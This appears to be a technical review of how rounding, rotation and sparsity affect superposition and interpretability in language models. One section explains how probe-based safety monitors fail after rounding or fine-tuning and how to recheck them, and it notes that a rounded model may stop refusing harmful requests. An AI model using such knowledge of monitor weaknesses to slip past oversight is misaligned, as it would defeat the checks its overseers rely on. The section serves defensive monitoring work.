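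### Features that are only on or off

The experiments described so far rounded the model and left the autoencoder's feature values at full precision. Two studies instead left the language model unchanged and trained autoencoders whose features could only be 0 or 1.

An on-off feature always loses some information when the original feature's strength varies. The best approximation adds the feature's direction at its average active strength whenever the feature is present. This preserves 1/(1 + c²) of the feature's squared strength, where c is the standard deviation of its active strength divided by the average. The share is 75% if strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, and 50% if the standard deviation equals the average.

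In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried to make features easier to explain by removing differences in strength. They kept the k largest feature values on each token and set them to 1. In ordinary autoencoders, a feature often has a clear meaning when its value is high but not when it is low. One feature's higher values, for example, occurred in the documentation inside Python code, while its lower values occurred in all sorts of text. Most of the experiments used transcoders, a variant of autoencoders that predicts a layer's output from its input.

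The on-off versions rebuilt activations less accurately, and the language model's predictions got worse when these reconstructions replaced the originals. Quirke and colleagues also scored how well people might understand the features. They had a language model explain each feature from examples, then use the explanation to predict where else the feature was active. On-off features scored higher on average in SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights, but ordinary features scored slightly higher when the average was weighted by how often each feature was active.

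The reason was a group of on-off features that were active very often and had no clear meaning. One was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information that low strengths used to carry had moved into these features. In a single training run on a model with 1.7 billion weights, the on-off version scored higher on both measures (0.880 to 0.779 without weighting and 0.801 to 0.658 with it), so the disadvantage may not be general. Some features' scores are also too high. One feature with a perfect score for detecting words about searching missed several instances of "search".

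Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) addressed overly frequent features in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Their autoencoder sets a feature to 1 if its input is zero or more, and to 0 otherwise. Training penalizes features that are active too often or tend to occur together across a batch of examples. This largely prevented very frequent features in the layers of Llama 3.2 that they examined.

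They compared the on-off autoencoder with several ordinary ones. Its reconstruction error was about 1.3 to 2 times that of the closest competitor, which keeps only the largest feature values on each input. Another ordinary autoencoder had a far lower error in some layers. The on-off version found the most features with at least some usable explanation in four of five settings. At layer 11 of the 1-billion-weight model, for example, it found 3,882, compared with 2,540 for the closest competitor. But its average explanation score was lower than that competitor's in all five settings.

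The larger number of features doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents more properties. Cho and colleagues note that an on-off code may split one graded property, such as the amount of red in a color, into several features.

Their most informative experiment gave each feature more than one bit while keeping the number of directions constant.

| Bits per feature | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻³) | Features with a usable explanation | Average explanation score |
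|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

Increasing the precision of each feature's value from one bit to four removed 40% of the error, and three-quarters of that improvement came with the second bit. How strongly a feature is active therefore carries information beyond whether it is active, but a coarse value captures much of it. Explanation scores hardly changed, so the extra precision did not make these features noticeably harder to explain.

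These results concern on-off feature values, not on-off neurons, which can still convey a feature's strength if their thresholds differ.

### Checking a monitor on the rounded model

A monitor built on a full-precision model usually raises an alarm when a probe's score or a feature's reading exceeds a fixed threshold. That threshold is the first thing to recheck after rounding, because a shift that affects all scores equally doesn't change the AUC. In Varshney's artificial data, such a shift left the AUC unchanged at 0.804, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 74% to 55%, close to guessing.

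Engineers can find such a shift by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and plotting the new scores against the old ones. If the points lie on a line parallel to the line of equal scores but above or below it, a new threshold should fix most of the problem. If the line is flatter and the points are more scattered, the signal has weakened relative to the noise, and the probe needs repair. In Varshney's data, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal.

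A failing probe can sometimes be repaired without new labels. Duan ran unlabeled prompts through the original and changed models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 failing cases in the test, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC or bringing AUC back above 0.70.

The false alarm rate needs its own test, with many more examples than estimating AUC requires. If a monitor is set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, 1,000 such prompts will produce about 10, give or take 3 by chance. A rise to 1.3% could not be distinguished from chance variation in a sample of that size.

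The test should use the exact format used in deployment, including any rounding of activations or the key-value cache, and should cover every layer the monitor reads. If the monitor relies on individual autoencoder features, each should be checked separately, starting with those that have low peak activations. The model's behavior should also be tested directly, since the rounded model may stop refusing harmful requests even if the monitor still detects them. All of these checks should be repeated after any later fine-tuning, because in Duan's tests fine-tuning disabled about one probe in seven, while rounding alone disabled none.

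## How rounding depends on the neuron axes

Rounding acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on both the overlap between feature directions and their orientation relative to the neuron axes. In an earlier example, the directions (9, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 1, 1), with an overlap of 0.24, became identical when each weight kept only its sign. One rotation turns them into (6, 4, 4, 4) and (6, −4, 4, −4). Their overlap is still 0.24, but their signs are now (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which are perpendicular. Applying the same rotation again restores the original pair, so a rotation can also cause rounding to merge two directions that would otherwise have stayed distinct.

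Engineers use rotations to round language models to 4 bits. Rotating the activations before rounding keeps a few neurons with very large values from making the rounding of ordinary values less accurate. The rotation leaves superposition unchanged, but each rotated neuron mixes many features.

### One large activation

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons with activations near 1, except for one outlier at 60. If the whole vector shares one scale factor, the outlier sets the step size. At 8 bits the step is 60/127 = 0.47, so 0.8 and 1.1 both round to 0.94. At 4 bits the step is 60/7 = 8.6, so every activation below 4.3 rounds to zero. This erases any feature that does not use the outlier neuron, even one that overlapped with no other feature.

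*llm int8 and emergent features* (Dettmers, 2022) gives an example with nine ordinary values and an outlier of −67. Without the outlier, 8-bit rounding changes only two of the nine, each by 0.01. With the outlier, three become zero, and five others, whose magnitudes ranged from 0.28 to 0.53, all end up with a magnitude of 0.53.

A separate scale factor for each neuron would avoid the problem, but most hardware does not support this. A matrix multiplication adds up contributions from all the neurons, so the hardware would have to apply each neuron's factor before adding.

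### Where outliers come from

Outliers became a practical problem as language models grew. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) counted about 150,000 activations with a magnitude of at least 6 as a model with 6.7 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens, all of them in six neurons of the residual stream. In a 13-billion-weight model, simple 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.5 to 19.1, higher than that of a model half the size rounded in the same way.

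Setting at most seven of these outlier neurons to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while setting seven random neurons to zero raised it by 0.1%. Dettmers and colleagues therefore kept the outlier neurons at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 8 bits, which restored the original perplexity. Dettmers suggests that models use outliers to suppress features that are irrelevant in context, but calls this account speculative.

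It was also unclear why the outliers sat on individual neurons. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices, which could work equally well with any set of axes. If a large feature pointed in a random direction, it would spread over all d neurons, with about 1/√d of its size on each. A network has a privileged basis if its neuron axes differ from other directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested for one by measuring the kurtosis of the activations, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values dominate. In a model with 200 million weights, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations.

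Rotating every weight matrix that touched the residual stream barely changed the trained model's loss, so the model did not depend on the stream's original axes to run. Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a different fixed rotation at each point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream. The outliers nearly disappeared, and the new model performed as well as the original.

They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this because small language models trained with plain gradient descent had no privileged basis.

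More recent work has focused on massive activations, which reach into the thousands but occur on only a few tokens, usually the first token or punctuation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks of layers create them, later blocks pass them along, and blocks near the end cancel them. Normalization, which rescales each token's vector before each block, makes the vectors of all the affected tokens nearly identical, so the model can use them as a constant.

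Models can also perform well without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Adding a second normalization step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity fell slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed outliers by changing three parts of training. They replaced Adam with the Muon optimizer for most weights, gave each normalization step a single scale factor, and added a matrix next to the embeddings that spreads large values over many neurons. The table shows average scores on 10 benchmarks for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The 4-bit columns show results with weights, activations and the key-value cache all rounded to 4 bits. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3.

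| Training | Excess kurtosis | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, feed-forward activations rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon, without all the other changes | 1,575 | 41.5 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| All changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

The first two models had similar kurtosis, yet rotation helped only the second, so kurtosis alone predicts 4-bit performance poorly. With all the changes, a 1.4-billion-weight model stayed free of outliers throughout training on a trillion tokens, which took only 2% longer than with Adam. *μnit Scaling* (2025) also describes models with up to 13 billion weights that were trained in an 8-bit format and had no outliers in the inputs to their blocks.

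### Rotating before rounding

Most existing models do have outliers, and rotation can reduce them without retraining. According to *DFRot* (2024), a method called QuIP was the first to use random rotations to make rounding easier. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, then found a way to rotate the residual stream at no extra cost when the model runs:

1. Fold the scale factors of each normalization step into the next weight matrix. These factors act on single neurons, so they would interfere with a rotation. The rest of the step divides the vector by its length, which a rotation does not change.
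2. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q, which means that multiplying by its transpose Qᵀ undoes it.
3. Multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by Q, so that the stream holds Qh instead of h.
4. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ. A layer with weights W then computes (WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh, as before.
5. Round the new weights, and round the rotated activations as the model runs.

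The model's output stays the same through step 4. QuaRot uses a Hadamard matrix for Q. Its entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d, so it spreads each neuron's value evenly over all the neurons. With four neurons, one such matrix turns (60, 1, −1, 2) into (31, 28, 30, 31). Rounding this to 4 bits and rotating back gives about (59.8, 2.2, −2.2, 2.2). The small values are inaccurate but have the right signs, whereas rounding the original vector gives (60, 0, 0, 0).

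The benefit grows with width. With 4,096 neurons, an outlier of 60 adds or subtracts 60/64 = 0.94 at each neuron. If the other activations have a standard deviation of 1, the largest rotated value is about 4.6, so the 4-bit step is about 0.65 instead of 8.6. By the noise formula in the previous section, rounding then adds an error of about 0.19 to a typical feature's reading.

A rotation can also create an outlier. The four-neuron matrix turns (30, 30, 30, 30) into (60, 0, 0, 0), and *Rotation Is Token-Blind* (2026) points out that every fixed rotation has some input like this. Randomly flipping signs in the Hadamard matrix makes the model's usual large activations unlikely to line up with such an input. In tests on models that reconstruct 3D geometry, a fixed rotation with uneven entries raised the score after rounding from 74.3 to 84.2. A fixed Hadamard matrix reached 85.7, and a randomized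 one reached 86.9.

### Measured gains at 4 bits

All layers add to the same residual stream, so they normally have to share one rotation. That rotation can be folded into the weights, as can a second one inside each attention head. Two more have to be computed while the model runs. One acts on the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, after the model has added position information. The other acts on the activations inside each feed-forward block.

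*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how these rotations affect accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning tests, with weights, activations and the key-value cache all at 4 bits. All the 4-bit versions used GPTQ to round the weights.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, no rotation | 4 bits, folded rotations | 4 bits, all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.9 | 36.8 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
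| Llama 2 70B | 72.9 | 35.6 | 62.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 40.5 | 52.6 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.0 | 41.3 | 52.4 | 68.6 |

The folded rotations recovered 37% to 71% of the accuracy lost to rounding, and all the rotations together recovered 86% to 95%. The extra rotations made a model about 8% slower on a laptop. Ashkboos and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.10 for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B with rotations, compared with 5.47 at full precision. An older method that shifts large values from the activations into the weights gave 83.12.

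Liu and colleagues also tried 100 random rotations of Llama 2 7B, rounding the weights and activations to 4 bits each time. The best rotation scored 13 points higher than the worst. Before rounding, all the rotated models computed the same function and had the same overlaps between feature directions, so the gap came entirely from how the directions were turned relative to the neuron axes. They therefore trained the folded rotations to minimize the rounded model's loss while keeping the original weights fixed. The trained rotations beat the best random one.

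*ReSpinQuant* (2026) gives each layer its own rotation and approximately corrects the mismatch between rotations when layers add their results together. *PrismQuant* (2026) keeps one rotation for the residual stream and calculates it from the activations of all layers, although each layer would do better with its own.

Massive activations are harder to handle because they remain large after rotation. Rotation can spread an activation of 3,818 over 4,096 neurons, but this still adds or subtracts about 60 at each one, so a 4-bit step would be about 9. *OffQ* (2026) chooses a rotation that shifts a whole group of neurons by the same amount and stores that shift separately as an offset, so only the smaller differences around the offset need to fit into the 4-bit range. *SmoothRot* (2025) handles values above 1,000 inside the feed-forward blocks by scaling the neurons before rotating them, which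 closed a further 10% to 30% of the gap to the original model.

### The same superposition on different axes

If two feature directions are u and v, their overlap after a rotation is

(Qu) · (Qv) = u · (QᵀQv) = u · v

The same features therefore interfere with one another by the same amounts. A readout rotated by the same Q returns the same values as before, and any measure of superposition based on overlaps gives the same result for both models. Rounding the weights changes the overlaps because it moves each direction separately. Liu and colleagues found that rounding errors in the weights were smaller after rotation, so rotating first should also help preserve the original overlaps.

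A Hadamard rotation greatly changes what individual neurons respond to. Suppose a feature of strength 5 sits on one neuron out of 4,096. After the rotation, it contributes only 5/64 ≈ 0.08 to each neuron, where the typical activation is about 1. The feature cannot be detected from any single neuron, and every neuron responds slightly to every such feature. Rotating a model to make it easier to round can therefore make its neurons harder to interpret, so polysemantic neurons in a rotated 4-bit model are not evidence that low precision increased superposition.

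A researcher who knows Q can reverse this loss of readability. Multiplying the activations by Qᵀ restores the original axes, apart from rounding error, and multiplying an autoencoder's directions by Q adapts them to the rotated model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows that a similar correction can work even when nobody knows the rotation in advance. Autoencoders trained on one copy of Pythia-70M failed completely on other, separately trained copies, but explained 85% to 99% of the variance after a single fitted rotation. Individual features still matched only partly, with scores of 0.25 to 0.44, probably because separately trained models differ by more than a rotation.

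A model trained without outliers may have no earlier set of axes to restore, because its neurons may have mixed features throughout training.

### Neurons after a nonlinearity

Changing the surrounding weights cannot compensate for every rotation of the neurons just after a nonlinearity. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If a two-neuron Hadamard matrix rotates (1, −1) first, the ReLU receives (0, 1.41) and leaves it unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) proves that the only invertible changes of axes the surrounding weights can absorb are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number.

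Language models often use smoother functions than ReLU, but the same problem arises. QuaRot and SpinQuant therefore apply the nonlinearity on the original axes and rotate the result just before rounding it. Before that rotation, the neurons are the same as in the original model, apart from errors caused by earlier rounding. Rotation mainly makes the residual stream and the vectors inside attention harder to read.

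The residual stream may have had few readable neurons to begin with. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that there is little reason to expect the residual stream's features to line up with its neurons. Godfrey and colleagues measured a related effect in image models by counting the neurons that matched a concept people recognize. In a network with a ReLU on the layer's output, this number fell as they rotated the axes away from the neurons, but it did not fall in two networks without an activation function there.

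These were image models at ordinary precision, and Adam-trained language models have a privileged basis, so the result may not carry over. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), one of the most relevant studies of rounded language models, found that the number of neurons that never activate stayed about the same at 4 and 8 bits, while the effect on the number of neurons carrying duplicate information varied between models. The study did not test whether people could still tell what a neuron responds to.

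Nobody appears to have compared how well people can label a language model's neurons before and after a quantization rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated a 70-billion-weight model in only five minutes. Labeling neurons in the original and rotated versions, each at 16 and 4 bits, would show how much of any change in how well people can label them comes from the new axes and how much from the rounding.

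## Whether single neurons are easier to read at low precision

Am8ryllis proposed ternary weights and on-off neurons in the hope that people could understand a language model by studying its logic. Low precision makes each neuron's rule simple. With ternary weights and on-off inputs, a neuron counts its active inputs with weight +1, subtracts the count of those with weight −1, and turns on if the result reaches a threshold. But a neuron with a simple rule can still respond to several unrelated features, and in the few experiments so far, rounding has not made neurons easier to understand. Researchers have had more success with sparse networks, where most weights are zero or most neurons are off.

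### A simple rule with several meanings

Suppose a neuron has five on-off inputs and the rule

on if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − n₄ − n₅ ≥ 2

The neuron turns on if at least two of the first three inputs are on and the last two are off, or if the first three are all on and exactly one of the last two is on. That covers 6 of the 32 possible input combinations, and anyone can check them by hand.

The layer described earlier, which computes six ANDs on four neurons, shows how little a person can learn from such a rule. The first neuron has weights that are all 0 or 1 and turns on if at least two of six inputs are active. It takes part in three unrelated ANDs, including "French and about cooking" and "medical and a question". Of the 15 possible pairs of inputs, three make one of these ANDs true, and the other 12, such as "French" with "medical", are interference. A person who sees that the neuron is on can't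 tell which of these happened without looking at the other neurons.

Even with low-precision weights, a neuron in a language model can depend on thousands of inputs, which makes it hard to read. BitNet b1.58 rounds only about 31% of weights to zero if they are normally distributed before rounding. A neuron with 4,096 inputs would then still depend on about 2,800 of them, and many of those inputs may be polysemantic too.

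### Turning a network into a logic circuit

Am8ryllis did not expect people to read such rules one by one, and planned to train a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in its neurons. With ternary weights and on-off neurons, simple circuits that add and compare binary numbers can replace the network's sums and thresholds. The network then becomes a finite-state machine, which moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules.

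Software could simplify this logic and remove unnecessary gates. A SAT solver, which either finds an input that satisfies a logical formula or proves that none exists, could then answer questions about the network. Am8ryllis suspected, based only on intuition, that a sparse enough circuit would separate into mostly independent modules, and thought the whole plan was unlikely to succeed.

Counting on-off inputs takes about five two-input gates per input. A model with a billion ternary weights, 31% of them zero, would need about 3.4 billion gates before simplification. If 99% of the weights were zero, it would need about 50 million. Am8ryllis expected SAT solvers to struggle with millions of connections, and suggested using graph-drawing software to find smaller parts of the circuit to give them.

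Simplification might also leave superposition in place. The four-neuron layer makes mistakes when three inputs are active, and software that preserves every output has to preserve those mistakes. If an engineer could specify that no more than two inputs are ever active, the software could replace the layer with six AND gates, one for each new feature, which would remove the superposition. For a language model, nobody knows how to specify which combinations of inputs never occur.

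Some researchers train logic circuits directly. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes the closest method to Am8ryllis's proposal. Each neuron is a gate with two inputs, which are chosen at random before training and then stay fixed. During training, the neuron outputs a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates, using smooth formulas in place of on-off logic. For example, xy replaces "x AND y", and x + y − xy replaces "x OR y". After training, each neuron keeps only its most probable gate, which leaves a pure logic circuit.

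Researchers have mostly tested logic-gate networks on small sets of images. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) extends the tests to datasets with thousands of classes. According to the paper, researchers had previously considered large numbers of classes infeasible because a network could need as many as 102,400 output neurons per class.

### What solvers can prove

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to check the fairness of small logic-gate networks that made predictions about people from tables of personal data, such as credit records. The solver searched for two people who differed only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, but received different predictions, at least one of them with confidence above a chosen level. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the result holds for every possible input, which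 ordinary testing can't guarantee.

Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, so the largest had about 900. Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest confidence level at which the guarantee held, with an eight-hour limit. They succeeded for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer on German Credit, which has 16 attributes per person, compared with 7 to 9 in the other four datasets.

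Binarized networks, in which every neuron has on-off inputs and outputs, have similar limits. According to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), earlier exact methods worked only for networks with a few layers and hundreds of neurons. The paper makes the search more efficient by adapting a SAT solver to handle the neurons' counting rules directly. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes another approach, expressing the network as constraints on whole numbers.

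The billion-weight ternary model would have almost four million times as many gates as the largest network that Kresse and colleagues tested. Properties of a language model can also be harder to specify. A solver can check a claim about ethnicity because ethnicity is one of the network's inputs. To check that a language model never helps with a dangerous request, someone would first have to define "dangerous request" in terms of tokens or find the neurons that represent it. Verification can therefore prove useful facts about a network without explaining what any of its neurons mean.

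### Addition with binary and ternary weights

Li tested whether low-bit weights lead a network to learn a simpler method. The task was addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113, like hours on a clock. Earlier researchers had worked out how a small full-precision transformer does this. The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and compares the result with every possible answer. In a simplified version with one rotation speed f, the score for answer c is

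cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 only for the correct answer, but the next-best answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several speeds, which give each wrong answer different scores.

Li hoped that a network with binary weights would learn a more discrete method that people could follow more easily. The network had one layer, with 4 attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons. It learned a method similar to the full-precision network's, and a few rotation speeds stood out in both its embeddings and its outputs. But the patterns were noisier, and formulas based on a single speed explained less of each neuron's behavior. Li concluded that the binary network seemed harder to interpret. A ternary network fell between the binary and full-precision ones.

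Li could train the network only by keeping the embedding and output layers at full precision, so only the layers between them had binary weights. This weakens the test considerably, because a full-precision embedding can store the sines and cosines of the rotations directly, and the network therefore had little need for a different method. Li also used only the simplest training technique and could not establish which of several known rotation-based methods the network had learned.

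Li argues more generally that binary weights are unlikely to lead to a better algorithm, because a full-precision network can copy any binary network's weights. This argument is weaker for readability, because restricting weights to binary values could still help by ruling out solutions that are hard to read. Li suggested trying other tasks and real language models, but nobody appears to have published a follow-up.

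### Neurons in rounded language models

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad rounded the weights of trained language models to 8 and 4 bits. They first counted dead neurons, whose activation stayed at or near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. In the first layer of Phi-2, the share fell from 21.51% to 21.46%. The other models had almost no dead neurons at any precision.

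They also counted salient neurons, those whose estimated contribution to the model's answers was more than 80% of the largest in their layer. The table gives the totals for three layers of each model on a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
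| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding spreads decisions over more neurons in smaller models and concentrates them in fewer neurons in larger ones. Llama 2 7B doesn't fit this pattern, and five models are too few to establish it. The drop in Mistral came almost entirely from the first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142. In the other two layers combined, it went from 974 to 971. The definition could exaggerate such changes, because if one neuron's contribution grows, many others can fall below 80% of it without changing.

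Pairs of neurons with nearly the same activations became 14% less common in Phi-2 at 4 bits but 8% more common in Llama 2 7B. None of these measurements shows whether a neuron responds to one feature or several, because a neuron can be active, important, and unlike every other neuron and still be polysemantic. The tests did not go below 4 bits, where rounding would have larger effects. They also did not include models rotated before rounding, and rotation mixes the neurons in a way that rounding alone does not.

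Full-precision neurons may also be more useful than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a language model's behavior takes about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. A study of low-bit neurons would therefore need a full-precision model for comparison, because finding some meaningful neurons in a ternary model would not show that low precision had helped.

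### Sparse weights

Ternary weights limit the values a connection can have, but they remove far fewer connections than high sparsity does. A neuron with 2,048 possible inputs keeps about 1,400 connections under the BitNet b1.58 rule, but only about 20 if 99% of the weights are zero.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models of this kind on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The remaining weights could take any value, so these were not low-precision networks.

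Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. In it, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

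Gao and colleagues estimate that these more readable sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Some neurons in the sparse models remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had lower loss and smaller circuits, which supports the LessWrong commenter who welcomed a huge, sparse network.

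They also tested on-off activations by allowing each neuron in a circuit only two values. This often worked, though the results were noisy. It generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, even though models with fewer had smaller circuits. Am8ryllis wanted both sparse weights and on-off neurons, and these results suggest that the two goals may conflict. A neuron could be understood without on-off values. One had three clear levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

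Small circuits can be misleading, however. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but that the search could also find circuits the model did not use. In one test, the correct answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, which makes no sense in the test sentences. The search still found a circuit of about 30 neurons and other components that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10. Drori attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training itself.

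The LessWrong commenter had predicted that people could label individual weights in such a network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this with an automated method:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write a short rule describing those places.
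3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. The rule passes if the first recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and the second no more than 25%.
4. Repeat the test on new text.

About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models passed reliably. In two models that Drori trained with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. Only 0.4% passed in Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. Sparsity therefore made weights much easier to label, but most of the nonzero ones still had no short description that worked.

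Later sparse models have been larger. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights. At the highest sparsity, 90% of these are zero and about 42 million are nonzero. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes it as a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

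### Sparse activations

Researchers can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Each feed-forward block in their main model had 8,192 neurons but kept only the 8 largest activations for each token.

A language model described each neuron from examples, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in new text. The accuracy of these predictions measured how readable the neurons were. Guessing would be right half the time.

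| Neurons per block | Active neurons | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | No limit | 56.5% |
| 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

To be easier to read and still predict text about as well as the dense model with 1,024 neurons per block, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons. Width alone helped much less. Making the dense model 32 times as wide raised its score by only about 10 points. Language models with one-bit weights and precise activations need layers only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide, so that extra width would probably do little to make their neurons easier to read.

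Korznikov and colleagues also trained a narrower, dense block to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. The dense neurons became polysemantic without any change in numerical precision.

All these experiments varied sparsity at ordinary precision. Nobody appears to have trained sparse models at several bit-widths and compared how well people or automated methods can describe their neurons. Such an experiment could show whether ternary weights make a sparse network easier to read.

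### Interference weights

Even when every feature direction in a model is known, it can be hard to see how the features affect one another. The strength of the connection between two features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call a virtual weight in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, depends on how much the direction that one feature writes to overlaps with the direction that the other reads from. In the wheel with three features and two neurons, every pair of features has a virtual weight of −0.5, although the features are unrelated. Virtual weights that exist only because directions overlap are called interference weights.

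Removing interference weights could in principle make a trained network's weights easier to interpret. Ternary rounding sets small weights to zero, but in one of the toy models that Olah and colleagues trained, no size cutoff could separate interference weights from useful ones because their sizes overlapped.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a one-layer model. For the token "IN" near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output favors "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only do harm. Across the model, helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss by only about 0.01, while removing the smallest ones raised it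 much more.

Another, more basic obstacle is that rounding acts on the model's 2.9 million stored weights rather than directly on the roughly 331 million virtual weights they combine to produce. Rounding can add interference as well as remove it, as it did in the wheel.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that weight-sparse training avoids the problem if each neuron represents one feature, because the connections between features are then the stored weights, most of which are zero. Gao acknowledges that such models are very expensive to train.

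Training with rounding in place might still reduce interference weights, since it could lead the network to directions whose overlaps are exactly zero. The ternary toy network with five neurons lost its weak overlaps, though the effect should be smaller in wider layers. Nobody appears to have tested this in a language model. Turner and colleagues' model is small enough to retrain with ternary weights, and repeating the measurements would show whether fewer of its virtual weights were harmful.
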